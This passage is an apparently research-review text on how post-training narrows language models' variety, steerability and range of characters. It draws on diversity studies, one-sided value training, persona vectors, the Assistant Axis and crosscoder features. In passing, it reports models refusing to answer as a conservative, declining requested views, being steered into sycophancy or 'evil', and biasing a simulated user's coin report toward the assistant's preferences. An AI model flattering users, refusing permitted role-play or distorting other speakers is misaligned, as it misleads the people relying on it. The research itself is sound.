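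The three summarization tasks are an exception in the researchers' own figures. Without reasoning, variety rose substantially on all three, and on one it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. The summaries also became much worse. On the task where variety doubled, the judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38 percent of the time with reasoning and only 13 percent without, so the extra variety may have consisted largely of bad summaries. For opinions and stories, the evidence supports the researchers' view that the narrowing is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

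They also say that no change at the time of use can solve the problem by itself, but they tested only one such change. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested another by removing the chat template. Assistants normally receive a prompt inside this template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Yun and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models nine tasks, with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one Llama assistant, removing the template doubled semantic variety on a story-completion task from 0.19 to 0.38. Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant", without the special markers, still produced less variety than using no template.

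Cues that an assistant is speaking narrow a model's output. In one experiment, a cheerful greeting made base models choose the same metaphors for time. Removing such cues from post-trained models widens their output again, so part of the default narrowing depends on context even after post-training. It is less certain how much of the regained variety is useful, because these diversity scores don't separate good answers from poor ones.

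### Counting only correct answers

Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss this explains on six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Any loss that remains among the correct answers is narrowing, and the rest comes from removing wrong answers.

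On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about the form of an answer, 83 percent of the fall in variety remained among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64 percent on the three mathematics tasks and below 10 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The paper gives 38 percent for MBPP, another set of programming problems, but its detailed results imply a higher figure. Between the base model and Think, variety on MBPP fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. The drop among correct answers (0.132) is 65 percent of the overall drop (0.202). The same calculation for Instruct gives 62 percent, which leaves 38 percent, so the paper's figure is probably the share due to quality control.

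These shares are approximate, because the researchers could compare correct answers only on problems where a model had produced at least two. A base model that solves a quarter of the problems mostly solves easy ones, which may have fewer sensible solutions. If so, the method understates how varied the base model's correct answers could be, and therefore how much of that variety post-training removes.

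IFEval is the most informative of the six tasks for studying characters. A mathematics checker accepts only one answer, but an IFEval checker might test only whether a text has the required number of words, so the writer can be cheerful or bitter and hold any opinion. Because IFEval rules out so few answers for their content, removing bad answers explains little of the loss.

### One answer that covers several

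Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) make the best-known case for a benign explanation of the loss in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers shared about twice as many words with one another as the base model's did. They also averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model's.

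Lake and colleagues suggest that one long answer can contain the content of several short ones. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content a chat-model answer covered. Base-model answers with content that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. In one example, the base model produced a block of computer data instead of an answer.

They also sorted answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", where "other" included anything off the subject. Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often and more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

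A balanced answer could well be an improvement for someone who wants to learn about a dispute, but it is a loss for simulating people, at least by default. Few people who believe that the gender pay gap is a myth would answer a question about it by setting out both sides. A summary in one even-tempered voice reports both opinions but doesn't show how someone who holds either one would answer.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model can already do what the chat model does. They gave the base model example questions with answers from the chat model and, in the most successful versions, a short summary of the answer they wanted it to imitate. They took five answers from the base model and kept the one most similar to a chat-model answer, measuring similarity by the share of word stems in common. On the open-ended questions, the average similarity was 0.33, almost the same as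 the 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. On the controversial questions, it was 0.31 compared with 0.36.

The comparison favors the base model, since it sets the best of five attempts against an average and the prompt gives away much of the content. It is still fair evidence that the chat model's answers lie within the base model's range, as the persona selection model would predict. But it tests only whether a base model can imitate an assistant, not whether the assistant can still imitate everyone the base model could. Lake and colleagues say they didn't study opinions linked to identity.

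### More good answers, even if they are more alike

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) agree that preference training makes a model's good answers more alike, at least in code, but argue that users should care about how many different good answers they get.

One study used 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified only the input, so a program could do anything sensible with it. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs, all distinct, and a preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs, but only 14 distinct ones. The preference-trained model repeats itself more, but it still gives a user more distinct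 working programs.

Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored much higher on this combined measure than their base models (Cohen's *d* = 1.29), and also higher than models that had only gone through SFT (*d* = 0.77). But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models did.

They extended the argument to stories, with another language model as the judge. The score for a pair of stories was

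$$d = V_1 \times V_2 \times (1 - S)$$

where *V₁* and *V₂* are the judged qualities of the two stories and *S* is their similarity, all between 0 and 1. Preference-trained models again beat base models by a wide margin (1.53). Without the quality terms, they did far worse than the base models (−4.58).

Quality strongly affects the score because the quality of both stories is multiplied in. If two stories of quality 0.4 have a similarity of 0.2, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.13. If training raises the quality to 0.8 but also raises the similarity to 0.6, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.26. The score doubles even though the stories differ half as much. This may suit a user who wants a few good drafts, but the score does little to show whether the model can still write in as many different voices.

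### When a different answer isn't a bad one

An unpopular opinion or a rude reply, unlike a wrong sum, isn't an error if the aim is to represent the people who hold such opinions or write such replies. On open-ended tasks, judges score quality by looking for helpfulness, depth or good storytelling. Even a faithful imitation of a curt, incurious man would score badly on all of these, so its loss would look like the removal of a bad answer. These scores therefore aren't enough to show whether anything valuable was lost.

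Base models do wander off topic or produce text that nobody would send as an answer, and an unknown part of the 78 percent must be of this kind, so not all of the loss on PRISM is a loss of opinions. A fairer test would discard only incoherent or off-topic answers, whatever their tone or opinion, and compare the rest. The sorting by Lake and colleagues comes closest, because it puts off-topic answers in their own category. The plain yes and no answers that became rarer were on topic, so the removal of bad answers can't explain their decline. Together with the IFEval result, this makes it likely that a good part of the default narrowing on open questions is a real loss of variety.

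Even genuine narrowing across repeated answers is only indirect evidence that a model can simulate fewer characters. A model could give 16 different answers that all sound like the same kind of person, or give the same answer 16 times and still write a convincing character who disagrees with it when asked. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their measures don't show which perspectives disappeared.

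There is some evidence from the Olmo 3 family that a model can lose variety in its answers without losing the ability to simulate different characters. SFT removed most of the variety on contested topics and stories, but *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* found that the same step usually made the model's answers change more when it was given a character description. Some of that larger change may be caricature, but if the model had simply lost its other characters, we would expect its answers to change less.

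## Training a model toward one view and asking it for the other

Dierking and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of training on steerability. They started with models that could take either side of a question, trained them to favour one side, and checked during training whether the models could still take the other side when told to.

### Six values with two sides each

The questions came from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set built to measure the cultural leanings of language models. GPT-4 wrote its 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, and research students checked them by hand. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends, or poles, of one of six dimensions. The dimensions come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on differences between countries.

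| Dimension | Low pole | High pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, authority open to question | Deference to hierarchy |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice and goals |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility, comfort with ambiguity | Predictability and clear structure |
| Achievement | Cooperation, care, quality of life | Competition, status, material success |
| Long-term orientation | Tradition and nearer benefits | Perseverance for future benefits |
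| Indulgence | Duty and self-restraint | Freedom to enjoy life |

The questions cover seven areas of life. Dierking and colleagues kept all the questions about work and family and a third of the rest for testing (1,536 questions), and used the other 1,417 for training. They used SFT to train twelve copies each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-4, with one copy trained toward each pole of each dimension. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini by DPO and Llama-3.1 by RLHF. They increased the pressure by training for longer and, in DPO and RLHF, by raising beta.

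### One question, three prompts

One question is about how detailed you would like your trip itinerary to be. One answer is a plan with specific dates, times and locations, and the other is to leave the plans open. Suppose a copy of the model has learned to choose predictability on questions like this one.

The default prompt gives the question with the answers labelled A and B, and asks the model which it would do. We expect this copy to choose the detailed plan.

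The steering prompt adds a principle, such as being comfortable with ambiguity and preferring flexibility, and instructs the model to follow it without exception, even against the model's own preference. The correct answer is therefore now the open plan.

The recognition prompt contains the same principle, question and answers, but asks only which answer fits the principle better. It tells the model that its own preference doesn't matter.

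Dierking and colleagues showed the answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both poles, and as recognized only if it matched both poles to the right answers. A model that guessed would pass either test on about a quarter of the questions, and a model that always gave the same answer would never pass.

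They also removed the listed answers and asked the model to respond in a few sentences of its own. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7 according to which pole they supported, with 4 meaning balanced.

### What one-sided training does first

Under SFT, all three models were soon choosing the trained side on nearly all test questions, well before they had seen every training question once. The ability to take the opposite side fell too, though much more slowly when the models answered in their own words. These are the averages for the twelve Llama-3.1 copies:

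| Training updates | Multiple choice: followed both poles | Free answers: support for trained pole by default | Free answers: support for opposite pole when asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Final | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

(The default starts at exactly 4 because the copies come in opposite pairs, so the original model's leanings cancel out.)

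After 48 updates, the default view in free answers had made about three quarters of its eventual shift, but support for the opposite view when requested had made less than a third of its eventual drop. Sampled free answers from GPT-4.1 mini also stayed on the requested side through most of training, and their support for it declined only at the last two checkpoints.

The effects spread to subjects outside the training data. The final Llama copies followed both poles on 0.5 percent of new questions from familiar areas and on about 1 percent of questions about work and family. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports a similar spread in politics, where models fine-tuned on narrow, harmless-looking content took extreme positions on subjects they hadn't trained on. When asked about Black people, one model with right-leaning economic training attributed remaining disparities mainly to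 skills and preferences rather than discrimination.

The gap between multiple-choice and free answers is the most important result on whether the ability to express the opposite view remains in the model after training. At update 1,314, the Llama copies chose the trained side under both instructions on almost every question. When they had to write a few sentences for the opposite side, their answers still leaned toward that side on average. A model couldn't argue for flexibility about a particular trip if it had lost all ability to work out what flexibility would recommend. The average may combine good answers with answers that ignored the instruction, so some of the ability could be gone. But the models were trained on choosing between listed answers, and much of the multiple-choice collapse seems to be a habit of picking one kind.

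### A one-sided default with less loss of steerability

In DPO, the default became almost completely one-sided at every beta tested. GPT-4.1 mini's steerability fell below 25 percent at a beta of 20 but stayed above 80 percent at a beta of 0.5, so a developer could have had nearly the same default while losing much less steerability. The default moves even under a strong tie to the starting model because the preferences were unanimous. When labelers always prefer one answer, no finite reward gap matches their preferences, so training keeps moving the model toward that answer.

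The RLHF results are harder to interpret. At the end of training, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on 52 percent of questions at a beta of 5 (weak pressure), 69 percent at 20 and 92 percent at 1,000 (strong pressure). Multiple-choice steerability fell faster under stronger pressure. In free answers, steerability depended on the length of training instead of on beta, but the copies trained under weak pressure ended up least steerable. Averaged over both steering directions, the copies scored 4.31 at a beta of 10 and 5.38 at 1,000.

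General damage to the models might explain this. The KL penalty in this experiment covered only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it did not limit changes to the rest of the model's output. The prompt asked for only the letter A or B. The original model gave those letters a combined probability of more than 90 percent, but at a beta of 10 the final copies gave them only 13 percent. A model that has changed this much may follow instructions badly for reasons unrelated to the view it was trained on.

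Dierking and colleagues also tested less unanimous labels by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. At the highest pressure, copies trained with 25 percent reversed chose the majority's side by default 93 percent of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels. With 45 percent reversed, they still did so 70 percent of the time. The reward model in the 25 percent case had learned the majority's side as a general rule and applied it to almost every new question. Xiao and colleagues predicted this amplification of majorities, although here the disagreement was between questions, not between people answering the same one.

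### Can't or won't

A model may fail to give the requested answer because it can't identify that answer, or it may identify the answer and still give another. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and the recognition prompt is meant to distinguish them. In Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76 to 11 percent while steerability fell from 88 to 0.9 percent. Across checkpoints, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller group of questions, recognition succeeded but steering failed, which is consistent with a "won't" failure. Dierking and colleagues conclude that "won't" failures account for only a small share of the loss of steerability.

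That conclusion depends on the recognition test measuring what the model knows, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does. A model that could no longer tell which answer fits which principle should score around 25 percent by guessing, so a score of 11 percent suggests something else went wrong. The trained copies were probably giving their usual answer even though the question didn't ask for it, which would make them fail the test whether or not they could still tell the answers apart.

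The two tests are also nearly the same task. In the multiple-choice steering test, the model has to select the option that best matches the principle, and in the recognition test, it has to identify which option aligns with the principle better. It would be surprising if only one score had collapsed. Once both scores are close to zero, most failures have to coincide even if the tasks are unrelated.

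Steering doesn't always require success on the recognition test either. Before training, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 followed both poles was 12 percentage points higher than the share it recognized. The difference was larger when Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, using the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles. Before training, the model recognized 13 percent of these questions and followed both groups on 46 percent. One-sided SFT raised recognition to 33 percent but lowered steerability to 31 percent.

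In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics, while Gemma-2-9B-IT usually complied. Kabir used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found that political statements activated about seven times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Switching off a small set of political features in Gemma made it refuse more often. Kabir argues that some refusals therefore come from a lack of ability rather than a safety rule.

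The intervention shows that this kind of damage can cause refusals. It is weaker evidence about why Llama refuses, because the feature counts come from two different autoencoders, and Llama's was built for its base model. Kabir also didn't test the base models' behaviour, so if Llama does lack something, its base model may have lacked it too.

### Getting the other side back

Dierking and colleagues then tried to reverse the loss by training the final SFT copies of Llama-3.1 only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. Recognition and steerability on the test questions both rose above 90 percent after a small number of updates and ended at 94 and 95 percent, respectively. At that point, the models still chose the originally trained side by default on 90 percent of questions.

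The recovery extended to work and family, where steerability was at least 93 percent. All twelve copies recovered, the weakest to 77 percent. Two of them had less stable defaults. The copy trained toward tradition and nearer benefits kept its default on only 35 percent of questions, and the one trained toward competition and success on 74 percent.

We would expect this if the model had kept the opposite view and only stopped using it. Relearning a value from scratch, well enough to apply it to unfamiliar subjects, should take more than a few updates. But Dierking and colleagues warn that the similar wording of the two prompts may explain part of the improvement. Training a model to pick the option that matches a principle is almost direct practice for the steering test.

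Free answers provide a partial check because they use a quite different steering prompt, which asks the model to write as though it had long held a viewpoint, without restating that viewpoint. After recognition training, these answers scored 6.63 out of 7 in both directions, compared with 6.28 for the original model, so the improvement wasn't limited to choosing between A and B. However, the judge discarded about 13 percent of the answers as malformed, and in one of the copies it discarded most of them.

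Recovery also can't fully explain these results, because the retrained models did better than the original. Recognition was 76 percent in the original model and 94 percent after retraining. On the political survey questions, recognition rose to 64 percent and steerability to 66 percent, both well above the original model's scores. Recognition training must therefore have taught the models something new, perhaps only to read this sort of prompt more carefully. Giving the original model the same training would show how much of the gain had nothing to do with recovery, but Dierking and colleagues don't report that comparison.

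The free-form answers written before any retraining are therefore better evidence that the ability survived than the recovery is, because the model had no chance to relearn it. The recovery also shows that the loss is easy to reverse, which may matter more to a developer than whether the ability survived or was easily relearned.

### How much of this applies to real assistants

Each copy was trained repeatedly on a few hundred questions about one value, with the same side always the right answer. Commercial post-training mixes many subjects and aims, and it often teaches a model not to take sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared models' political stances with those in politicians' social media posts, and found that instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in a Gemma model, 0 to 11.4 percent in a Llama model and 5.1 to 16.2 percent in a Qwen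 model. A neutral default may be easier to override than a partisan one, but nobody has run the controlled experiment with neutrality as the trained answer.

The losses in released models are smaller. In Sorensen and colleagues' test, the post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama were only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than their base models on World Values Survey questions. The prompts in that test gave examples instead of stating a view, so these figures are not directly comparable with the fall from 88 percent to almost nothing. They do suggest that Dierking and colleagues' experiment shows how a model can lose steerability but doesn't measure how much a typical assistant has lost.

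The starting models also limit what the experiment can show. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant. Dierking and colleagues call their Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 starting points base models, but they use that term for any model their training began from, and don't say whether these two had been through post-training. Llama-3.1 followed detailed instructions so well at the outset that it probably had. So for at least one of the three models, and probably two, the experiment shows what further one-sided training does to an assistant, not what is lost when a base model first becomes one.

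Comparing the base and post-trained versions of a model tells us more about the effects of post-training. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, with and without an instruction to judge as a member of a particular demographic group. In instruction-tuned models, the instruction moved the ratings closer to those of real people from majority groups and further from those of people from minority groups. The 11 base models that were paired with instruction-tuned versions didn't show this asymmetry, so instruction tuning is a likely source of it.

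Studies that tested only released assistants also found that steering a model against its own leaning is harder. *CLASH* (2025), which asks models to judge high-stakes dilemmas from a character's point of view, found that the more a model preferred a value, the less steerable it was. Describing the character in the third person helped. In *Model vs. User* (2026), steering against a model's preferred value often wore off, and some models had drifted to the opposite side by the end of the conversation. A model may therefore pass the single-turn tests that Dierking and colleagues used and still be unable to hold a view for long.

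Other studies found that assistants do shift their political answers when given a character to play. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), assistants played explicitly ideological characters. Every model moved in the intended direction for right-wing authoritarian characters, and every model with at least 70 billion parameters also did so for left-wing libertarian ones. Larger models sometimes responded more strongly, particularly when the character was far from their usual position. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes an experiment by Batzner and colleagues in which six commercial models played the leaders of German parliamentary groups and shifted toward those parties' positions. These studies measure how far answers move, not whether they match what such people think, and they don't compare the assistants with base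 models. Still, today's assistants are far from the near-total collapse that one-sided training can produce.

This evidence covers only values and political positions, which are part of a character. Dierking and colleagues tested each copy only on the dimension it had trained on, so their results don't show whether a copy trained to prefer predictability would also have trouble deferring to a boss when told to. If it did, the training would have damaged instruction-following in general rather than access to a particular view. They also never asked for two values at once. To simulate a traveller who leaves every plan open but always obeys the tour guide, a model would have to combine poles from two dimensions and also speak like that traveller, which multiple-choice answers can't show.

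## What remains inside the model

Prompting alone can't show whether a missing character is gone or only hidden. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers the network computes as it reads or writes, look for patterns that correspond to characters, and compare a base model's patterns with those of its post-trained version.

### How to find a trait in a network's activity

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If sarcastic text tends to shift the point one way and sincere text the opposite way, the direction from sincere to sarcastic represents sarcasm.

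The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version. Given the name and description of a trait, a program writes some prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the direction is

$$v = \text{average activation with the trait} - \text{average activation without it}$$

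Researchers test the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes. When Anthropic did this to two small assistants from the Qwen and Llama families, the "evil" vector made them talk about unethical acts, and the "sycophancy" vector made them flatter the user.

The same vectors track the effects of both prompts and training. Activity along a vector showed, before the model began its answer, which trait a prompt would bring out. Training on mathematical solutions with mistakes made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. The researchers could predict such shifts from how strongly the training data activated each vector. Marks and colleagues count this overlap as evidence for the persona selection model. They also report that the "evil" vector breaks down into smaller components for themes such as insults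 and psychological manipulation, and that these components are active when a model reads pretraining text on the same themes.

This, together with the earlier finding that directions from base models still steer their post-trained versions, is good evidence that the ingredients of many unpleasant characters survive post-training. But steering only shows that a network can produce a behaviour when someone artificially changes its internal activity. An ordinary prompt may never produce the same activity.

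### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They studied three assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and began with 275 roles that ranged from editors and gamers to oracles and ghosts. For each role, they used five prompts that told the model to play it, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters.

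Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, Lu and colleagues grouped full and partial performances separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. They then averaged the middle-layer activations within each remaining group, so each role had up to two vectors.

Next they subtracted the average of all the vectors and ran a principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Capturing 70 percent of the variation took four of these directions in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

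The first component was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the most extreme roles mark the ends, the models' default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end. It was much nearer the middle on the next nine components, at least 0.27 from either end.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. This direction is similar to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

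The map shows that post-trained models still represent many characters differently from one another and from the assistant. It can't show which characters they have lost, because a role a model could no longer play would have produced too few responses to get a vector. Averaging also hides the variety within a role, since a model that gave 1,200 responses as the same pirate could have the same average as one that played hundreds of different pirates.

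### Moving a model away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher. Models usually accept these roles but still say they are AI systems. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" while steering them away from the assistant end of the axis.

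All three models then took on other roles more fully. In the role of an economist, Qwen said without steering that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama's new identities were about evenly split between humans and nonhumans, while a large majority of Gemma's were nonhuman.

This result favours latent survival, because the researchers brought out a fuller performance without retraining. But the grader checked only whose perspective an answer took, not whether the economist was believable. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role. In one example, Gemma called itself the gavel and the scale of justice when told to act as a judge who follows precedent. Few judges talk like this, so steering a model away from the assistant doesn't necessarily make it more like a real person.

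Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. How much a model's range narrows by default therefore depends partly on what people usually ask assistants to do.

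### The same map in a base model

Gemma 2 27B also has a public base version. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained model's responses through it, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine close to 0, so the components are very similar, though not identical. Of the ten roles nearest the two ends of the first component, only the bohemian, the bard and the engineer are on both models' lists.

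The vectors for individual roles were even more similar, with cosines above 0.99. But activations also reflect grammar, subject matter and everything else the responses have in common, so vectors for quite different roles could also have high cosines. The components are better evidence because the analysis first removes what all the roles share.

The main weakness is that the base model read text written by the post-trained model instead of generating its own. The experiment shows that the base model can distinguish a bard from a consultant in that text, but it doesn't show that the two models would generate the same range of characters. If the base model could write a hundred kinds of bard and the post-trained model only one, the two maps could still match, because both models would have read the same bard's words.

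It would be more informative to reverse the experiment, with the base model writing the characters and the post-trained model reading them. If the post-trained model could no longer tell some of them apart, that would be evidence of real loss. If it could, it would at least still be able to recognize characters it rarely writes.

In another test, Lu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having base models write their own text. They took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while those models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore already distinguished helpful professionals from other people before post-training. This is strong evidence about where the assistant character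 came from, but little evidence about how well the other characters have survived.

### How many features are new

Directions for roles and traits depend on what researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. They approximate each activation *h* as

$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

where *dⱼ* is the direction of feature *j* and *fⱼ* is how active that feature is. Only a small number of features are active at a time, which makes it easier to work out what each one represents.

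Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which an autoencoder trained on a base model also worked well on the post-trained version. This would be unlikely if post-training had replaced the network's concepts with new ones. The transfer isn't perfect, and it failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose weights changed unusually much between the base and chat versions.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, counted the features that were new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Both models process the same text, and each feature has a single activity level but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction shrinks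 towards zero. The paper classed a feature as chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and as shared if the shorter direction was at least four fifths as long as the other.

| Type of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 62,373 | 84.6% |
| In between | 11,216 | 15.2% |
| Chat-only | 134 | 0.2% |
| Base-only | 5 | under 0.01% |

The number of features that appear to be chat-only depends heavily on the method used to find them. An earlier kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but Minder and colleagues found that about two thirds of these were clearly also present in the base model.

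The new features mostly concern how an assistant behaves. Some are active when a user asks for something harmful, says something false or asks about the model's feelings. About 40 percent are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. This fits Yun and colleagues' finding that removing the chat template makes answers more varied.

The number of base-only features is more direct evidence about erosion, and five is very few. However, Minder and colleagues did not explore these features much, and they looked at only one middle layer of a small model. A shared feature can also have a different role in each model. The two models' directions for a shared feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9 in only 61 percent of cases. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

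A small number of new features can also have a large effect. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how much this closed the gap with the chat model's normal predictions. Adding about 1,600 of the most chat-specific features, or 2 percent of the dictionary, closed half the gap over the first few words of a response. The whole dictionary closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses. The part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary does not capture closed slightly more than that, so much of what post-training changed may not show up in the feature counts.

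The same test found no new features in a small Qwen model after long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, or in a Gemma model trained further on medical text. The Qwen result is therefore little evidence that RLVR disturbs a model less than SFT does. Both models were already assistants before this training, so the first conversion into an assistant may add more features than later specialization does.

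Marks and colleagues point out another possible bias. Features that a model learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features it learned in post-training. If so, researchers will tend to find the features learned from human text and overestimate how much post-training left unchanged.

Feature reuse is therefore good evidence that post-training preserves most of a model's concepts, but not that the model can still combine them into the same characters.

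### Raw text and a coin toss

If the old characters survive post-training, a model might return to them when nothing in the context suggests an assistant. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models usually continue raw text much as a base model would. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and continued with the file's technical settings rather than a poem.

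This supports the view that the general text predictor is still there beneath the assistant, but it is weak evidence about characters. Marks and colleagues describe their experience and give examples, without measuring how closely the continuations match a base model's. A notebook file also shows little of its writer's voice. A better comparison would have Claude and its base model continue thousands of diaries, letters and forum threads, and measure how well each predicts the real text.

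They also found a case in which the assistant's preferences affected another speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message that offered two tasks and said a coin flip would decide between them. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, which the model tends to choose, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly avoids. The message broke off just before the user reported the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time.

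Post-trained models often favour one option when asked for a random choice, which might explain one such result. To test this, Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five avoided ones and running each pair twice, with the sides swapped. The post-trained model still gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

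The result is surprising because the user was speaking, not the assistant. A fair coin doesn't depend on the assistant's preferences, and the user had no evident reason to misreport it. If those preferences can change what a simulated user says about a coin, they might also slightly change every other speaker the model simulates, including a voter's political views or a customer's temper. In terms of the mixture formula, post-training would have changed how the model simulates other characters, as well as how often it selects them.

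Marks and colleagues call this explanation persona leakage, but they give two others. The first is that the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the assistant's, and acts on them whoever is speaking. They associate this with the popular image of the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. The second is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer. In that case, the user could be an ordinary person, and the coin would still land the way the assistant would prefer.

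Leakage would make characters more like the assistant, even in stories that don't include it. A bias towards convenient events could leave the characters' personalities intact but still distort what happens to them. The coin experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the user's words and the outcome of the toss are the same piece of text.

The unwelcome task in the published example is harmful, so the model might simply have learned to avoid text that leads towards harmful content. Marks and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when it has to continue a document with instructions for making anthrax, even though the document contains no conversation. Repeating the coin toss with two harmless tasks, one of them dull, would show whether the effect depends on harm.

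### The assistant inside other characters

Looking at features while a model plays a role tests leakage more directly. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Are My Names* with the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B. In some samples, an emotional user wrote to the ordinary assistant. In others, the user wrote to a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy, each of which the model played after a one-line instruction. In a third group, the user asked for a story about a character with strong feelings.

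They examined features at the boundary between the user's turn and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". After removing features that were rare, equally active everywhere or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt, they counted how many of the rest each pair of settings shared:

| Layer (of 34) | Assistant and role-play | Role-play and story | Assistant and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
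| 17 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

Role-played characters had far more in common with the assistant than story characters did. Danilov and colleagues studied what individual features do by steering the model with them and examining the results. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and for each of the four role-played characters. Another feature represents Gemma's identity as a language model made by Google. It was active in 11 to 68 percent of samples, depending on the character, and was present even for the dog. In stories, each feature was active in at most about 2 percent of samples.

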